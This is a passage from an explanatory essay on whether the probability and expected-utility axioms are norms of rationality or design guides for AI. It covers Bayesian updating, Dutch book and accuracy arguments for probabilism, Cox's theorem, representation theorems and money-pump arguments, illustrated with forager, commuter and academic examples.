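# Are the axioms of probability and expected utility norms of rationality or guides to building AI?

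## What the axioms say and what they might be for

The axioms of probability are the standard conditions for coherence among credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as numbers from 0 (certainty that a proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). The axioms of expected utility are the standard conditions for coherent preferences between options whose results are uncertain. Coherence concerns only how attitudes fit together, so a person or machine that satisfies all the axioms can still be wrong about almost everything.

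Many philosophers hold that a rational agent must satisfy the axioms. For credences, this view is called probabilism. Economists and psychologists have used the same axioms to model how people choose, and computer scientists have used them to design programs that learn and act. People can easily shift between these uses without noticing.

### Credences and how they change

An example in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a course text on decision theory, involves a forager who has picked a mushroom and cannot tell whether it is a paddy straw, which is delicious, or a death cap, which is deadly. The forager has a credence of 0.8 in "paddy straw" and 0.2 in "death cap".

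To state the axioms in general, let Ω be the set of all the possibilities under consideration, exactly one of which is actual. A proposition is then a set of possibilities, namely those in which it is true, and Cr(A) is the agent's credence in proposition A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* lists three axioms:

- Non-negativity: Cr(A) ≥ 0 for every proposition A.
- Normalization: Cr(Ω) = 1.
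- Finite additivity: Cr(A ∪ B) = Cr(A) + Cr(B) whenever A and B cannot both be true. (A ∪ B is the proposition that at least one of them is true.)

The forager's credences of 0.8 and 0.2 satisfy the axioms. Credences of 0.8 and 0.3 would violate them, because the mushroom cannot belong to both species and the two numbers add up to more than 1. Less obviously, a coherent agent must have credence 1 in every logical truth, however long and difficult its proof, because a logical truth holds in every possibility and so is the set Ω. Philosophers call this demand logical omniscience.

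Conditional credence is credence on a supposition. The credence in X given E, written Cr(X | E), obeys the ratio formula:

Cr(X | E) = Cr(X ∩ E) / Cr(E), provided that Cr(E) is not zero.

Here X ∩ E is the proposition that X and E are both true. Bayes' theorem follows in a line, since Cr(H ∩ E) equals both Cr(H | E) × Cr(E) and Cr(E | H) × Cr(H):

Cr(H | E) = Cr(E | H) × Cr(H) / Cr(E).

The theorem is useful because one of the two conditional credences is often much easier to find than the other. For example, a forager wants to infer a mushroom's species from its spore colour, but a field guide lists the spore colour of each species.

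So far everything concerns credences at a single moment. Conditionalization is the rule for changing them, and it is an addition to the axioms, not one of them. An agent who learns E, and nothing more, should take as the new credence in each proposition X the old credence in X given E:

Cr_new(X) = Cr_old(X | E).

Suppose the forager leaves the cap on a sheet of paper overnight and finds what looks like a pink print in the morning. Paddy straws drop pinkish spores and death caps white ones, but lamplight can mislead, so let the forager's credence in seeing pink be 0.9 if the mushroom is a paddy straw and 0.05 if it is a death cap. Then

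Cr(pink) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.73, and

Cr(paddy straw | pink) = 0.72 / 0.73 ≈ 0.986.

The credence in "death cap" falls from 0.2 to about 0.014. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks the rule into two steps. The agent first sets to zero the credence in every possibility that the evidence excludes, here the two in which the print is not pink. The agent then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1. Conditionalization therefore preserves the ratios among the remaining credences. "Paddy straw and pink" started at 0.72 and "death cap and pink" at 0.01, and the ratio between them is still 72 to 1 after the update.

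The forager's initial 0.8 is a prior, a credence held before the evidence in question arrives. A forager who began at 0.1 could have followed the same rule just as correctly.

### Preferences and expected utility

Whether to eat the mushroom depends on more than what it probably is. The course text puts the value of a good meal at +1, of going hungry at −1 and of death at −100. Such numbers are utilities. They measure how strongly the agent wants an outcome, for whatever reason, selfish or not. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

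EU(option) = p₁ × u(o₁) + p₂ × u(o₂) + … + pₙ × u(oₙ),

where o₁ to oₙ are the possible outcomes and p₁ to pₙ their probabilities. Before the spore print, eating has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2, against −1 for going hungry. After the print, eating comes to about −0.38, still against −1, and the forager who maximises expected utility eats. Anyone who finds this reckless should blame the utilities. A forager with those three numbers will accept a risk of death of almost 2 percent for the sake of one meal, and the formula takes the numbers as it finds them.

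Few people could discover by introspection that death stands at −100. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern got round this by starting from preferences alone. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), A ≼ B means that the agent finds B at least as desirable as A, and A ∼ B means that the agent is indifferent between them. A lottery {pA, (1−p)B} yields A with probability p and otherwise B, and its prizes may themselves be lotteries. There are four axioms:

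- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options. For all A and B, either A ≼ B or B ≼ A (or both).
- Transitivity: the comparisons line up in an order. If A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change how they compare. If A ≼ B, then {pA, (1−p)C} ≼ {pB, (1−p)C} for any C and any p. Where the agent strictly prefers B, the preference between the mixtures is strict too, so long as p is above zero.
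- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B. If A ≼ B ≼ C, there is a p from 0 to 1 such that {pA, (1−p)C} ∼ B.

Completeness allows an agent to be indifferent between two options, but not to have no view on how they compare. Independence implies that a traveller who likes Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam must also like a coin toss between Bangkok and Cardiff at least as much as one between Amsterdam and Cardiff, because both tosses carry the same half chance of Cardiff. Continuity implies that an agent will risk even a terrible outcome for a modest gain if the chance of that outcome is small enough.

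Continuity also lets an observer measure utility. Suppose the traveller ranks Amsterdam lowest and Cardiff highest, and is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If we set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, Bangkok's is 3/4. If we set them at 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok's is 4. The numbers at the two ends of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, and only the relative sizes of the gaps are meaningful. The forager's −100 for death therefore means only that the drop from hunger to death is about fifty times the step from hunger to a good meal. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if the agent maximises the expectation of some utility function. This kind of result is called a representation theorem.

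Both halves of the theory grew out of gambling. As Moscati recounts in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility* (2023), Blaise Pascal, Pierre de Fermat and Christiaan Huygens priced a bet in the 1650s at its average payoff in money, and in 1738 Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with its utility. Versions based on axioms about preference came much later. In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out how to infer a person's credences and utilities from choices between bets. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti argued in 1937 that credences that break the probability axioms expose an agent to a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own credences but together lose money whatever happens. In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities in their lotteries to be objective chances, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative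 Theories of Rational Choice* points out that the formalism works equally well if they are read as credences. The statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 theory did not assume any probabilities at the start. Savage's agent chooses between acts whose outcomes depend on the state of the world. For example, breaking a sixth egg into an omelette gives a bigger omelette if the egg is good and a ruined one if it is rotten. If the agent's preferences among such acts satisfy Savage's axioms, they determine a probability for each event and a utility for each outcome.

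### Inductive inference

Much of the interest in credences comes from inductive inference, which is reasoning from what one has observed to what one has not. A commuter who has found the 8.15 train full every weekday for a month expects it to be full on Monday, though the month's observations don't entail that it will be. Similarly, a spam filter learns from messages that people have already sorted and must then classify new ones. Many rules would agree about every training message but disagree about the next one. A learner therefore needs an inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it favour some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well.

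Bayesians take credences and conditionalization as basic, so they treat induction as a matter of how far evidence should move a credence. On an older view, induction ends in an outright belief, as when a commuter concludes that the train will be full. A Bayesian who has seen a hundred ravens, all black, asks instead how much more confident to be that the next one will be black. Conditionalization gives an answer for each prior, but different coherent priors lead to different answers. The old problem of what justifies any inference from the observed to the unobserved therefore returns as a problem about priors.

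### Three jobs

Treated as requirements of rationality, the axioms are used to criticise people's credences and preferences. On this view, anyone who violates them is to that extent irrational, whatever the subject matter. In *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Lara Buchak compares this use to the role of logic for all-or-nothing beliefs. Logic determines which beliefs are consistent with one another, but not which are reasonable given the evidence. Buchak also says that the instruction to maximise expected utility is ambiguous. It may mean that an agent who already has certain utilities should maximise their expectation, or only that the agent's preferences should fit some utility function or other. Obeying the axioms is equivalent to following the second, weaker instruction, which a person could do while neglecting what they most want.

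A researcher can use the axioms to understand a reasoner without criticizing anyone who violates them. In Ramsey's method, for example, if someone wants a prize, cares nothing about coins for their own sake, and is indifferent between winning the prize on heads and winning it on tails, then that person's credence in heads is 0.5. This inference assumes only that the person is roughly coherent. In one of Buchak's examples, a woman generally takes an umbrella when the forecast gives at least a 50 percent chance of rain, but one day she leaves it at home when rain is nearly certain. An observer would still conclude that she minds getting wet a good deal more than carrying the umbrella, and would attribute the exception to carelessness. Psychologists and behavioural economists want to predict the exceptions, and most of them have given up expected utility as a description because people depart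 from it in regular ways. Ramsey's own reading of the theory changed. His 1926 paper interpreted probability psychologically, but *Probability and Partial Belief*, a note from 1929, instead interpreted its laws as a consistency condition.

Engineers can also use the axioms to guide design. They can write a system that stores explicit probabilities, updates them by Bayes' theorem and picks the action with the highest expected utility, or they can train a system by whatever method works and then test whether it is coherent. People also use the perfectly coherent agent more loosely, to imagine what very capable machines will be like. The essay *Against strong bayesianism* rejects the idea that Bayesianism defines an ideal which should inform how people think about less capable agents, but it does not object to Bayesian statistical methods. These positions are consistent, and overlooking this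 causes a good deal of confusion.

Success at one of these jobs does not guarantee success at the others, because each has its own test. In an example from Moscati, a man considers a five-euro lottery ticket with one chance in 10,000 of winning a holiday in Greece. He assigns a utility of 60,000 to the holiday and −7 to losing five euros, so the expected utility of buying is about −1. He may agree that buying the ticket is not sensible and then buy it anyway. His purchase is evidence against expected utility theory as a prediction of what he does, but not as a standard for what he ought to do. Economists also still rely on the theory in finance, partly, according to Moscati, because it is simple and adaptable. Those are good qualities in a model whether or not an investor who departs from it is irrational.

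A norm of rationality may also be a poor guide to building a machine. The encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* presents expected utility as a way of assessing the results of decision procedures, not as a procedure itself. A rational agent need only act as if maximising it. An agent with credences about thirty unrelated yes-or-no questions faces over a billion combinations of answers, and a program that stored a number for each one would soon run out of memory as questions were added. A designer may accept coherence as the mark of an ideal reasoner and still build something that takes shortcuts. Conversely, a spam filter that multiplies word probabilities may sort mail very well, but its success is no reason to call a forager with credences of 0.8 and 0.3 irrational.

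Some philosophers doubt that a single version of the theory could do even the jobs that concern human beings. José Luis Bermúdez distinguishes guiding one's own choices, assessing other people's, and explaining or predicting them, and argues that no single way of filling in the theory's details works for all three. Buchak (2009), in a review of Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*, finds that claim mostly convincing. One case is Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's experiment about a disease that threatens 600 people. People tend to prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the experimenters describe the same options as 400 deaths for certain and a one-third chance of no deaths, people tend to gamble. Someone assessing these answers will want to treat the two descriptions as the same choice, but someone predicting them has to treat them as different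 choices. Bermúdez also argues that the three roles depend on one another, and concludes that the theory can fill none of them. Buchak resists this conclusion because an assessor can consider things that the person deciding cannot deliberate about, such as whether that person set up the problem badly. A theory might therefore be a sound standard of assessment without being usable as a guide.

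## The case that rational degrees of belief obey the probability axioms

Suppose a commuter has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and a credence of 0.6 that it will not. Either number would be fine on its own, but they add up to 1.2, which violates the probability axioms. Probabilists hold that this makes the commuter irrational, whatever the weather turns out to be. Their two main arguments are that such credences justify bets that together are certain to lose money, and that some other credences would be more accurate whether or not it rains.

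### The Dutch book argument

Suppose a commuter has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain today and 0.6 that it will stay dry. The first credence seems to make 0.60 euros a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 euro if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. By the same reasoning, the commuter should think 0.60 a fair price for a second ticket, which pays 1 euro if the day stays dry. Buying both tickets costs 1.20 and returns exactly 1, so the commuter loses 0.20 in either weather. If both credences were 0.4, the commuter would lose the same amount by selling the two tickets for a total of 0.80 and paying out 1.

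De Finetti's theorem extends this to every violation of the axioms. If someone's prices for buying and selling such tickets break any axiom, some finite set of bets at those prices loses money in every possibility. Alan Hájek's *Dutch Book Arguments* proves the theorem one axiom at a time. A person who puts a negative price on a ticket will pay someone else to take it, although the ticket can never cost its holder anything. A person who values a ticket on a logical truth at less than 1 will sell it for that price and must then pay out the full 1. For additivity, Brian Skyrms's *Coherence* describes a bookmaker who trades contracts that each pay a pound of gold. The bookmaker values a contract on Stewball winning a race at one ounce, a contract on Molly winning at one ounce, and a contract on either horse winning at four ounces. A customer who buys the two separate contracts for two ounces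 and sells the bookmaker the combined one for four keeps two ounces whichever horse wins, because the payouts cancel.

This argument gives people a reason to obey the axioms only if those who obey them cannot lose in the same way. Kemeny and Lehman independently proved in 1955 that they cannot, closing what Hájek calls a loophole. When credences are coherent, every bet at a fair price has an expected gain of zero, and so does any finite set of such bets. A set that lost money in every possibility would have a negative expected gain, so no finite set of fair bets can guarantee a loss.

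These are results about prices, and it takes further premises to get from them to a conclusion about rationality. In Hájek's layout the argument runs as follows:

1. An agent's credences match its betting prices.
2. If betting prices violate the axioms, there is a Dutch book at those prices (the theorem).
3. If there is a Dutch book at an agent's prices, the agent is open to losing money whatever happens.
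4. An agent who is open to such a loss is irrational.

So an agent with incoherent credences is irrational. Only the second step is mathematics, and critics have attacked each of the others.

### No bookmaker need exist

One objection to the Dutch book argument is that most people never meet anyone trying to sell them a Dutch book, and those who do can decline to bet. Hájek compares the threat to the possibility of dying painfully in Venice. Anyone who goes there faces it, but that is no reason to stay at home. A second objection is that losing money is a practical fault rather than an epistemic one. The philosopher David Christensen imagines a "Bayesian Thought Police" that tortures people with incoherent credences. Incoherence would then be very imprudent, but the torture would not reveal any flaw in the victims' thinking.

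Skyrms answers that the cunning bettor is only a dramatic device. Ramsey, who introduced the idea, mentioned it "only in passing", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*. His main complaint was that the choices of a person with incoherent credences would depend on how the options were described. Together, the commuter's two tickets are worth exactly 1 euro whatever the weather, the same as a 1-euro coin, yet the commuter values the tickets at 1.20 euros and the coin at 1 euro. This is a mistake even if nobody exploits it, just as holding two contradictory beliefs is a mistake even if nobody points out the contradiction.

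That is a much better argument than a warning about bookmakers, but it assumes that two tickets together are worth the sum of their separate values. Someone might think 0.60 a fair price for either ticket alone and still refuse to pay 1.20 for both. Hájek imagines a traveller who needs the prizes from two bets to cover a bus fare, because one prize is too small. This traveller reasonably values the two bets together at more than the sum of their separate values. Skyrms replies that such cases concern money and goods, whereas payoffs measured by their utility to the agent add up by definition. Similarly, a quart of water mixed with a quart of alcohol makes less than two quarts of liquid, but this is not a counterexample to arithmetic.

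The reply works, but it needs a definition of utility, which is usually given through a representation theorem. Theorems like Ramsey's or Savage's already supply credences that obey the probability axioms, so Hájek concludes that the Dutch book argument may be redundant. Skyrms accepts much the same point, and says that any serious critic of the Dutch book argument must also question utility theory. The argument's force therefore depends partly on whether rational preferences must obey the axioms of expected utility.

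### Betting at one's credences

The first premise, that people bet at their credences, looks false of many real people. Some hate the anxiety of gambling and would turn down a ticket on rain at almost any price, however confident they were. Christensen therefore drops this premise and, as Hájek describes it, holds only that a credence of 0.6 in rain sanctions 0.60 as a fair price. Christensen then considers a simple agent who values only money, and values every euro equally. If the agent's credences sanction as fair a set of bets that is guaranteed to lose money, Christensen argues, those credences are defective, and they are also defective in anyone else who holds them. In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, Christensen also compares credences with ordinary beliefs. Being more confident of P than of "P or Q" seems to be the same sort of error as believing P but disbelieving "P or Q", and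 it has nothing to do with betting.

Brian Hedden has a more technical objection. Hedden thinks that all agents, coherent or not, should choose by expected utility. For the commuter, the expected gain from paying 0.60 for the ticket on rain is

0.6 × (1 − 0.60) + 0.6 × (0 − 0.60) = −0.12.

Refusing has an expected gain of zero, so the commuter refuses. Under this rule the commuter will never pay more than 0.50 for either ticket, which prevents the Dutch book.

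Richard Pettigrew gives two replies in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism* (2018). The first is that both ways of pricing the ticket are reasonable for someone with incoherent credences, so those credences at least permit a sure loss, which is bad enough. The second accepts Hedden's rule and shows that it can lead someone to choose an option that is worse whatever happens. Suppose the commuter, who is certain that it will either rain or not, can choose between a sure payment of 1.10 and a gamble that pays 1.00 if it rains and 1.01 if it stays dry. The sure payment has an expected utility of 1.10, and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1.00 + 0.6 × 1.01 = 1.206. The commuter therefore takes the gamble and ends up at least 0.09 worse off, whatever the weather.

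Pettigrew proves that Hedden's rule avoids all such choices only if the credences are coherent up to a constant factor, meaning that each is the same fraction of a genuine probability. We therefore cannot use the rule to explain what is wrong with someone who has credence 0.9 in every logical truth and has scaled all their other credences down to match. To rule out such credences, Pettigrew has to restore the original link between credence and price for cases in which the agent gives a proposition positive credence and its negation zero credence.

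### Accuracy

Some philosophers accept all these repairs but remain dissatisfied, because they wanted to know what is wrong with incoherent credences as a picture of the world. James Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, tried to answer them without mentioning bets. An outright belief is either true or false, but credences can be more or less accurate. The higher a credence in a truth, or the lower a credence in a falsehood, the more accurate it is. Joyce holds that a rational person must aim for credences that are as accurate as possible overall.

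The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for rating weather forecasts, is one way to measure the accuracy of credences. It gives a true proposition the value 1 and a false one the value 0, then adds up the squared differences between each credence and the corresponding truth value. (Some writers take the average instead, which doesn't affect the argument here.) A lower score means greater accuracy. If it rains, the commuter scores (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If it stays dry, the two terms swap and the total is the same. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case. The commuter can therefore work out in advance that the second pair of credences dominates the first, meaning that it is more accurate whether or not it rains.

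A diagram shows why, with the credence in rain on one axis and the credence in no rain on the other. The truth lies at (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the coherent pairs form the straight line between those two points. The commuter is off the line at (0.6, 0.6), and moving to the nearest point on it, (0.5, 0.5), brings the commuter closer to both ends. De Finetti proved the general result for squared error. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) describes two senses in which he used the word "coherence". The first is freedom from sure loss, and the second is that no rival set of forecasts has a smaller squared error in every case.

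Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, show that the argument works for any continuous proper scoring rule. It would be weak if it worked only for squared error. A rule is proper if a forecaster expects the lowest penalty by announcing their real credence and no other number. For instance, someone whose credence in rain is 0.6 expects a squared error of 0.24 by announcing 0.6 and 0.2425 by announcing 0.65. Predd and colleagues prove that, for any incoherent set of credences in a finite list of propositions, some coherent set scores better in every possibility, and that for any coherent set, no other set scores at least as well in every possibility. Like the converse of the Dutch book theorem, the second result is needed to show that coherent credences don't share the defect of incoherent ones.

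In the commuter's case, let s(1, x) be the penalty for a credence of x in a truth, and s(0, x) the penalty for a credence of x in a falsehood. Whatever the weather, the total penalty is s(1, 0.6) + s(0, 0.6) with a credence of 0.6 in each proposition, and s(1, 0.5) + s(0, 0.5) with 0.5 in each. A forecaster whose real credence is 0.5 expects a penalty of ½[s(1, x) + s(0, x)] from announcing x. If the rule is proper, this expected penalty is lowest at x = 0.5 and nowhere else, so the total is smaller with credences of 0.5 than with credences of 0.6.

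### Whether the measure assumes the answer

Not every plausible measure is proper. Predd and colleagues give the example of absolute error, the distance between credence and truth value. A forecaster with a credence of 0.6 expects an absolute error of 0.48 by announcing 0.6 but only 0.47 by announcing 0.65, so the rule rewards exaggeration. It also doesn't penalize the commuter's incoherence, because the commuter's credences of 0.6 and 0.6 have a total absolute error of 1 in either weather, the same as 0.5 and 0.5.

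With three propositions, absolute error favours incoherent credences. Suppose exactly one of three horses will win and a spectator has a credence of 1/3 in each. Their total error is 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3, or 4/3, whichever horse wins. A second spectator has a credence of 0 in each horse, even though they know one must win, and their total error is only 1. Squared error favours the first spectator, whose total is about 0.67, over the second, whose total is 1.

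So the choice of measure matters greatly, and it is fair to ask whether probabilists picked the one that gives the answer they wanted. Joyce himself accused Roger Rosenkrantz, an earlier defender of the Brier score, of begging the question. The standard definition is a reason for suspicion because it requires every coherent set of credences to have a better expected score than any rival, as calculated from those credences, but doesn't require this of incoherent sets.

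The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) sets out Joyce's 2009 argument that the correct measure of accuracy must be proper, meaning that anyone with coherent credences expects them to be more accurate than any others. If the measure were not proper, a person with certain coherent credences would expect some other credences to do at least as well, and could rationally switch to them. The original credences could then never be the only rational response to a body of evidence. But Joyce holds that for any coherent credences, there is some evidence to which they are the only rational response. Hájek has criticised this argument and Pettigrew has defended it. The argument assumes that coherent credences are sometimes uniquely rational. This is much weaker than the conclusion that incoherent credences are never rational, so the argument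 isn't circular, although someone with no sympathy for probabilism may reject the premise.

Some arguments for proper measures don't begin with coherence. Ben Levinstein, building on results by the statistician Mark Schervish, values a credence by the practical decisions it would lead a person to make, and arrives at proper scoring rules. A sceptic about propriety should take this argument seriously, though it brings back the practical considerations that Joyce had hoped to leave out.

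Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson raise a different difficulty, which is that a person may have to give up a credence that matches the evidence to guarantee greater accuracy. In their example, someone knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and has a credence of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Every pair of credences that dominates this one by the Brier score has a credence in heads other than 0.7. The example seems less troubling because a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads has a 0.3 chance of tails, so the person also had evidence about tails and ignored it.

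The dominance argument applies only where a person's credences don't influence the facts they are about. A mind reader who controls the weather could, for example, make one particular incoherent pair of credences about it very accurate whenever a person holds that pair. Any change to the pair would then make the person less accurate, even though some other pair would be more accurate if the weather stayed the same. Joyce and Pettigrew both accept that the incoherent pair is the rational one in this case.

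### Changing credences

A person could have coherent credences on Monday and completely different coherent credences on Tuesday, for no reason, without breaking the axioms. The philosopher Henry Kyburg thought this was a serious gap in the theory, and Ian Hacking argued that no argument from coherence could fill it. David Lewis then found such an argument, which Paul Teller published in 1973.

Take the forager again, waiting overnight for the mushroom's spore print. The forager's credence in a pink print is 0.73, and conditionalization requires a new credence of about 0.986 in "paddy straw" if the print is pink. Suppose the forager plans to move to 0.9 instead. In the evening, a bettor who knows the plan sells the forager two tickets at prices the forager thinks fair:

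- The first pays 100 euros if the mushroom is a paddy straw, and the bettor will refund the price if the print is not pink. It costs 98.63.
- The second pays 8.63 if the print is pink. It costs 6.30.

If the print is not pink, the forager gets a refund on the first ticket and loses the 6.30 euros spent on the second. If it is pink, the second ticket pays 8.63 euros. The bettor then buys back the first ticket for 90 euros, which the forager now thinks is fair, so the forager loses 8.63 euros on it. That loss cancels the payout from the second ticket, and the forager is again down 6.30 euros. If the forager had planned to move above 0.986, the bettor would have bought the first ticket from the forager in the evening and sold it back at the higher price the next day. The forager would still have bought the second ticket, with a payout equal to the loss on the first.

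Skyrms again treats the bettor as a way of exposing an inconsistency. In the evening the forager already has one price for a bet on "paddy straw" if the print is pink, and the plan contains another price for the same bet. This helps with an objection from Christensen. He points out that a husband and wife with different credences are jointly open to a Dutch book though neither is irrational, and asks why one person's credences on two different days should be held to a higher standard. In Lewis's argument, the inconsistency is between two prices that one person has on the same evening. For the same reason, the argument supports only a rule about plans, and *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) accordingly states that an agent ought to *plan* to conditionalize. Criticizing a forager who makes the right plan and abandons it overnight would take a separate argument.

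Hilary Greaves and David Wallace reached the same rule through accuracy, proving that the plan with the highest expected accuracy, by any proper measure, is to conditionalize. The forager's credences favour "paddy straw" by 72 to 1 among the possibilities with a pink print, so the best plan by such a measure is to adopt a credence of 72/73 in "paddy straw" if the print is pink. Both arguments assume that the agent will learn exactly one of a known list of mutually exclusive propositions. J. Dmitri Gallow (2019), in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import*, stresses that the betting theorems need assumptions of this kind about what evidence might arrive. Real evidence often doesn't fit them. A glimpse of a cloth by candlelight may raise someone's credence that it is green without making them certain of anything. Richard Jeffrey devised a more general rule for such cases, and Skyrms has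 given a Dutch book argument for it.

### Cox's theorem

The physicist Richard Cox published a further argument in 1946, which uses neither bets nor measures of accuracy. Cox represents the plausibility of one proposition given another as a single real number, and assumes that logically equivalent propositions have the same plausibility. The plausibility of "not A" must depend only on the plausibility of A, and the plausibility of "A and B" only on the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B given A. Cox also assumes that these two relationships are smooth, and that the second rises with each of its inputs. We can calculate the plausibility of "A and B and C" in two different orders, and both must give the same number. The rule for "and" must therefore be multiplication, apart from a possible change of scale, and the rule for "not" must then be subtraction from 1. So any plausibilities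 that meet the assumptions are probabilities on some relabelled scale. Later versions add the assumption that there are enough propositions for their plausibilities to come arbitrarily close to every value in the range, because the theorem can fail for a small finite set. A critic can also deny that every plausibility is a single number. The theorem also doesn't by itself show that the commuter is irrational. If 0.6 on the commuter's scale means that a proposition and its negation are equally plausible, relabelling turns both credences into 0.5.

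### What this establishes about a set of credences

For a finite set of credences in propositions that obey ordinary logic, and for any given continuous proper scoring rule, three conditions are equivalent: the credences satisfy the probability axioms; no finite set of bets at the matching prices loses money in every possibility; and no other set of credences scores at least as well in every possibility. To conclude that credences failing these conditions are irrational, we also need to assume either that a rational person does not put two values on the same thing, or that a rational person does not keep credences that are sure to be less accurate than others they could have had. Both assumptions are hard to reject for an ideal reasoner who can see all the logical connections.

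The theorems show that a set of credences is faulty as a whole, but not which credence should change. The only coherent pairs with a lower squared error than 0.6 and 0.6, whether or not it rains, have a credence in rain between about 0.49 and 0.51. But a commuter whose 0.6 credence in rain comes from a good forecast should keep it and lower the credence in no rain to 0.4, even though the squared error on a dry day will then be 0.72 instead of 0.52.

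## The case that rational preferences maximise expected utility

The stakes in the Dutch book argument are measured in utility, and utilities usually come from preferences that satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Someone who sees no reason to satisfy those axioms can therefore resist part of the case for probabilism. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage only show what follows if an agent satisfies the axioms, though people often cite them as a reason to do so. The main argument for satisfying the axioms is that a trader could get anyone who violates them to pay for something they could have kept for free.

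### What the representation theorems prove

The traveller described earlier ranks Amsterdam lowest and Cardiff highest, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Suppose the traveller is offered a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam. By independence, replacing Bangkok with the equally good lottery makes no difference, so the toss is as good as a 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, 3/8 is also the expected utility of the toss. The proof of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem can reduce every lottery in this way to some chance of the best prize and otherwise the worst. That chance equals the lottery's expected utility, and the traveller prefers whichever lottery has the higher chance. It is easier to prove the converse, that anyone who ranks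 options by expected utility satisfies all four axioms, because expected utility is an average and averages behave as the axioms require.

Savage derived probabilities from preferences instead of assuming them. Under one of his axioms, the sure-thing principle, if two acts have the same results whenever it rains, an agent's preference between them should not depend on what those results are. Under another, the size of the prize should not affect which of two events an agent would rather bet on. Someone who would rather bet on rain than on a train strike then counts as more confident of rain. Together with Savage's other axioms, such comparisons determine a single probability for every event, and a utility for every outcome once we choose a zero and a unit.

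Both theorems connect two descriptions of the same preferences. Anyone who doubts that rational people must maximise expected utility can doubt, for the same reasons, that they must satisfy the axioms. Buchak, who thinks rational people may care about risk in ways that expected utility forbids, has proved a representation theorem for a rival theory with weaker axioms, so the existence of a theorem can't tell us which axioms to obey. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, likewise argue that representation theorems cannot justify the rule that we should act as expected utility maximisers. (Whether the utilities in a representation correspond to anything the agent really wants is a further question.)

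The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses arguments from the long run. A person who takes the same gamble thousands of times will almost certainly average close to its expected value. This gives little guidance to a forager deciding whether to eat a mushroom that might be a death cap, because a fatal mistake would prevent them from repeating the gamble.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

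Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes an academic in 1955 with three possible contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because the extra prestige outweighs a small cut in pay, but prefers C to A because it pays so much more. The dean hands over A and then charges $20 for each swap, first from A to C, then from C to B, and then from B back to A. This is a money pump, because the academic ends up with the original contract and $60 poorer.

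*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out a serious flaw in the simple version of the argument. An academic who knew all the offers in advance could use backward induction, working out what they would do at the end and then reasoning back to the beginning. They would see that taking B leads to paying for A again, so they would stop at C, having paid once for a contract they preferred to the original.

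Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, designed a pump that works on people who look ahead. In the dean's office, the academic would start with A and know the whole schedule:

1. The dean offers to end the meeting for $20, leaving the academic with A.
2. If the academic refuses, the dean offers to replace A with B for free.
3. If the academic refuses again, the dean offers to replace A with C for free.

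At the third offer the academic would take C, since they prefer it to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave them with C, so they would take B, which they prefer. This means that refusing the first offer would leave them with B. If they prefer A to B by more than $20, they pay the $20 to keep A. They could have kept A without paying by refusing all three offers.

Some earlier money pumps relied on the assumption that people would keep trusting their own rationality after an irrational choice. This one doesn't, because every choice that backward induction recommends ends the meeting.

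The argument assumes that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something you could have kept for free. It also assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force you to do so in some possible situation, however unlikely, so the dean need not exist, and neither need the cunning bettor in the Dutch book argument.

Some critics, including Buchak, reply that the academic couldn't have kept A, since the academic knew they would later give it up. On this view, paying $20 was the best choice available. Gustafsson agrees that paying is sensible given the academic's preferences, but blames those preferences, because they put A out of reach. This is convincing against someone with cyclic preferences, because nothing else stopped the academic from refusing three times.

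### Gaps between options

An agent without cyclic preferences may still violate completeness. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson discusses someone who compares a career in law with a career as a clarinettist and doesn't want to judge either to be at least as good as the other. If the person were indifferent, they would prefer law once it paid an extra 1,000 euros a year. If the extra money doesn't settle the matter, the person has a preferential gap rather than being indifferent.

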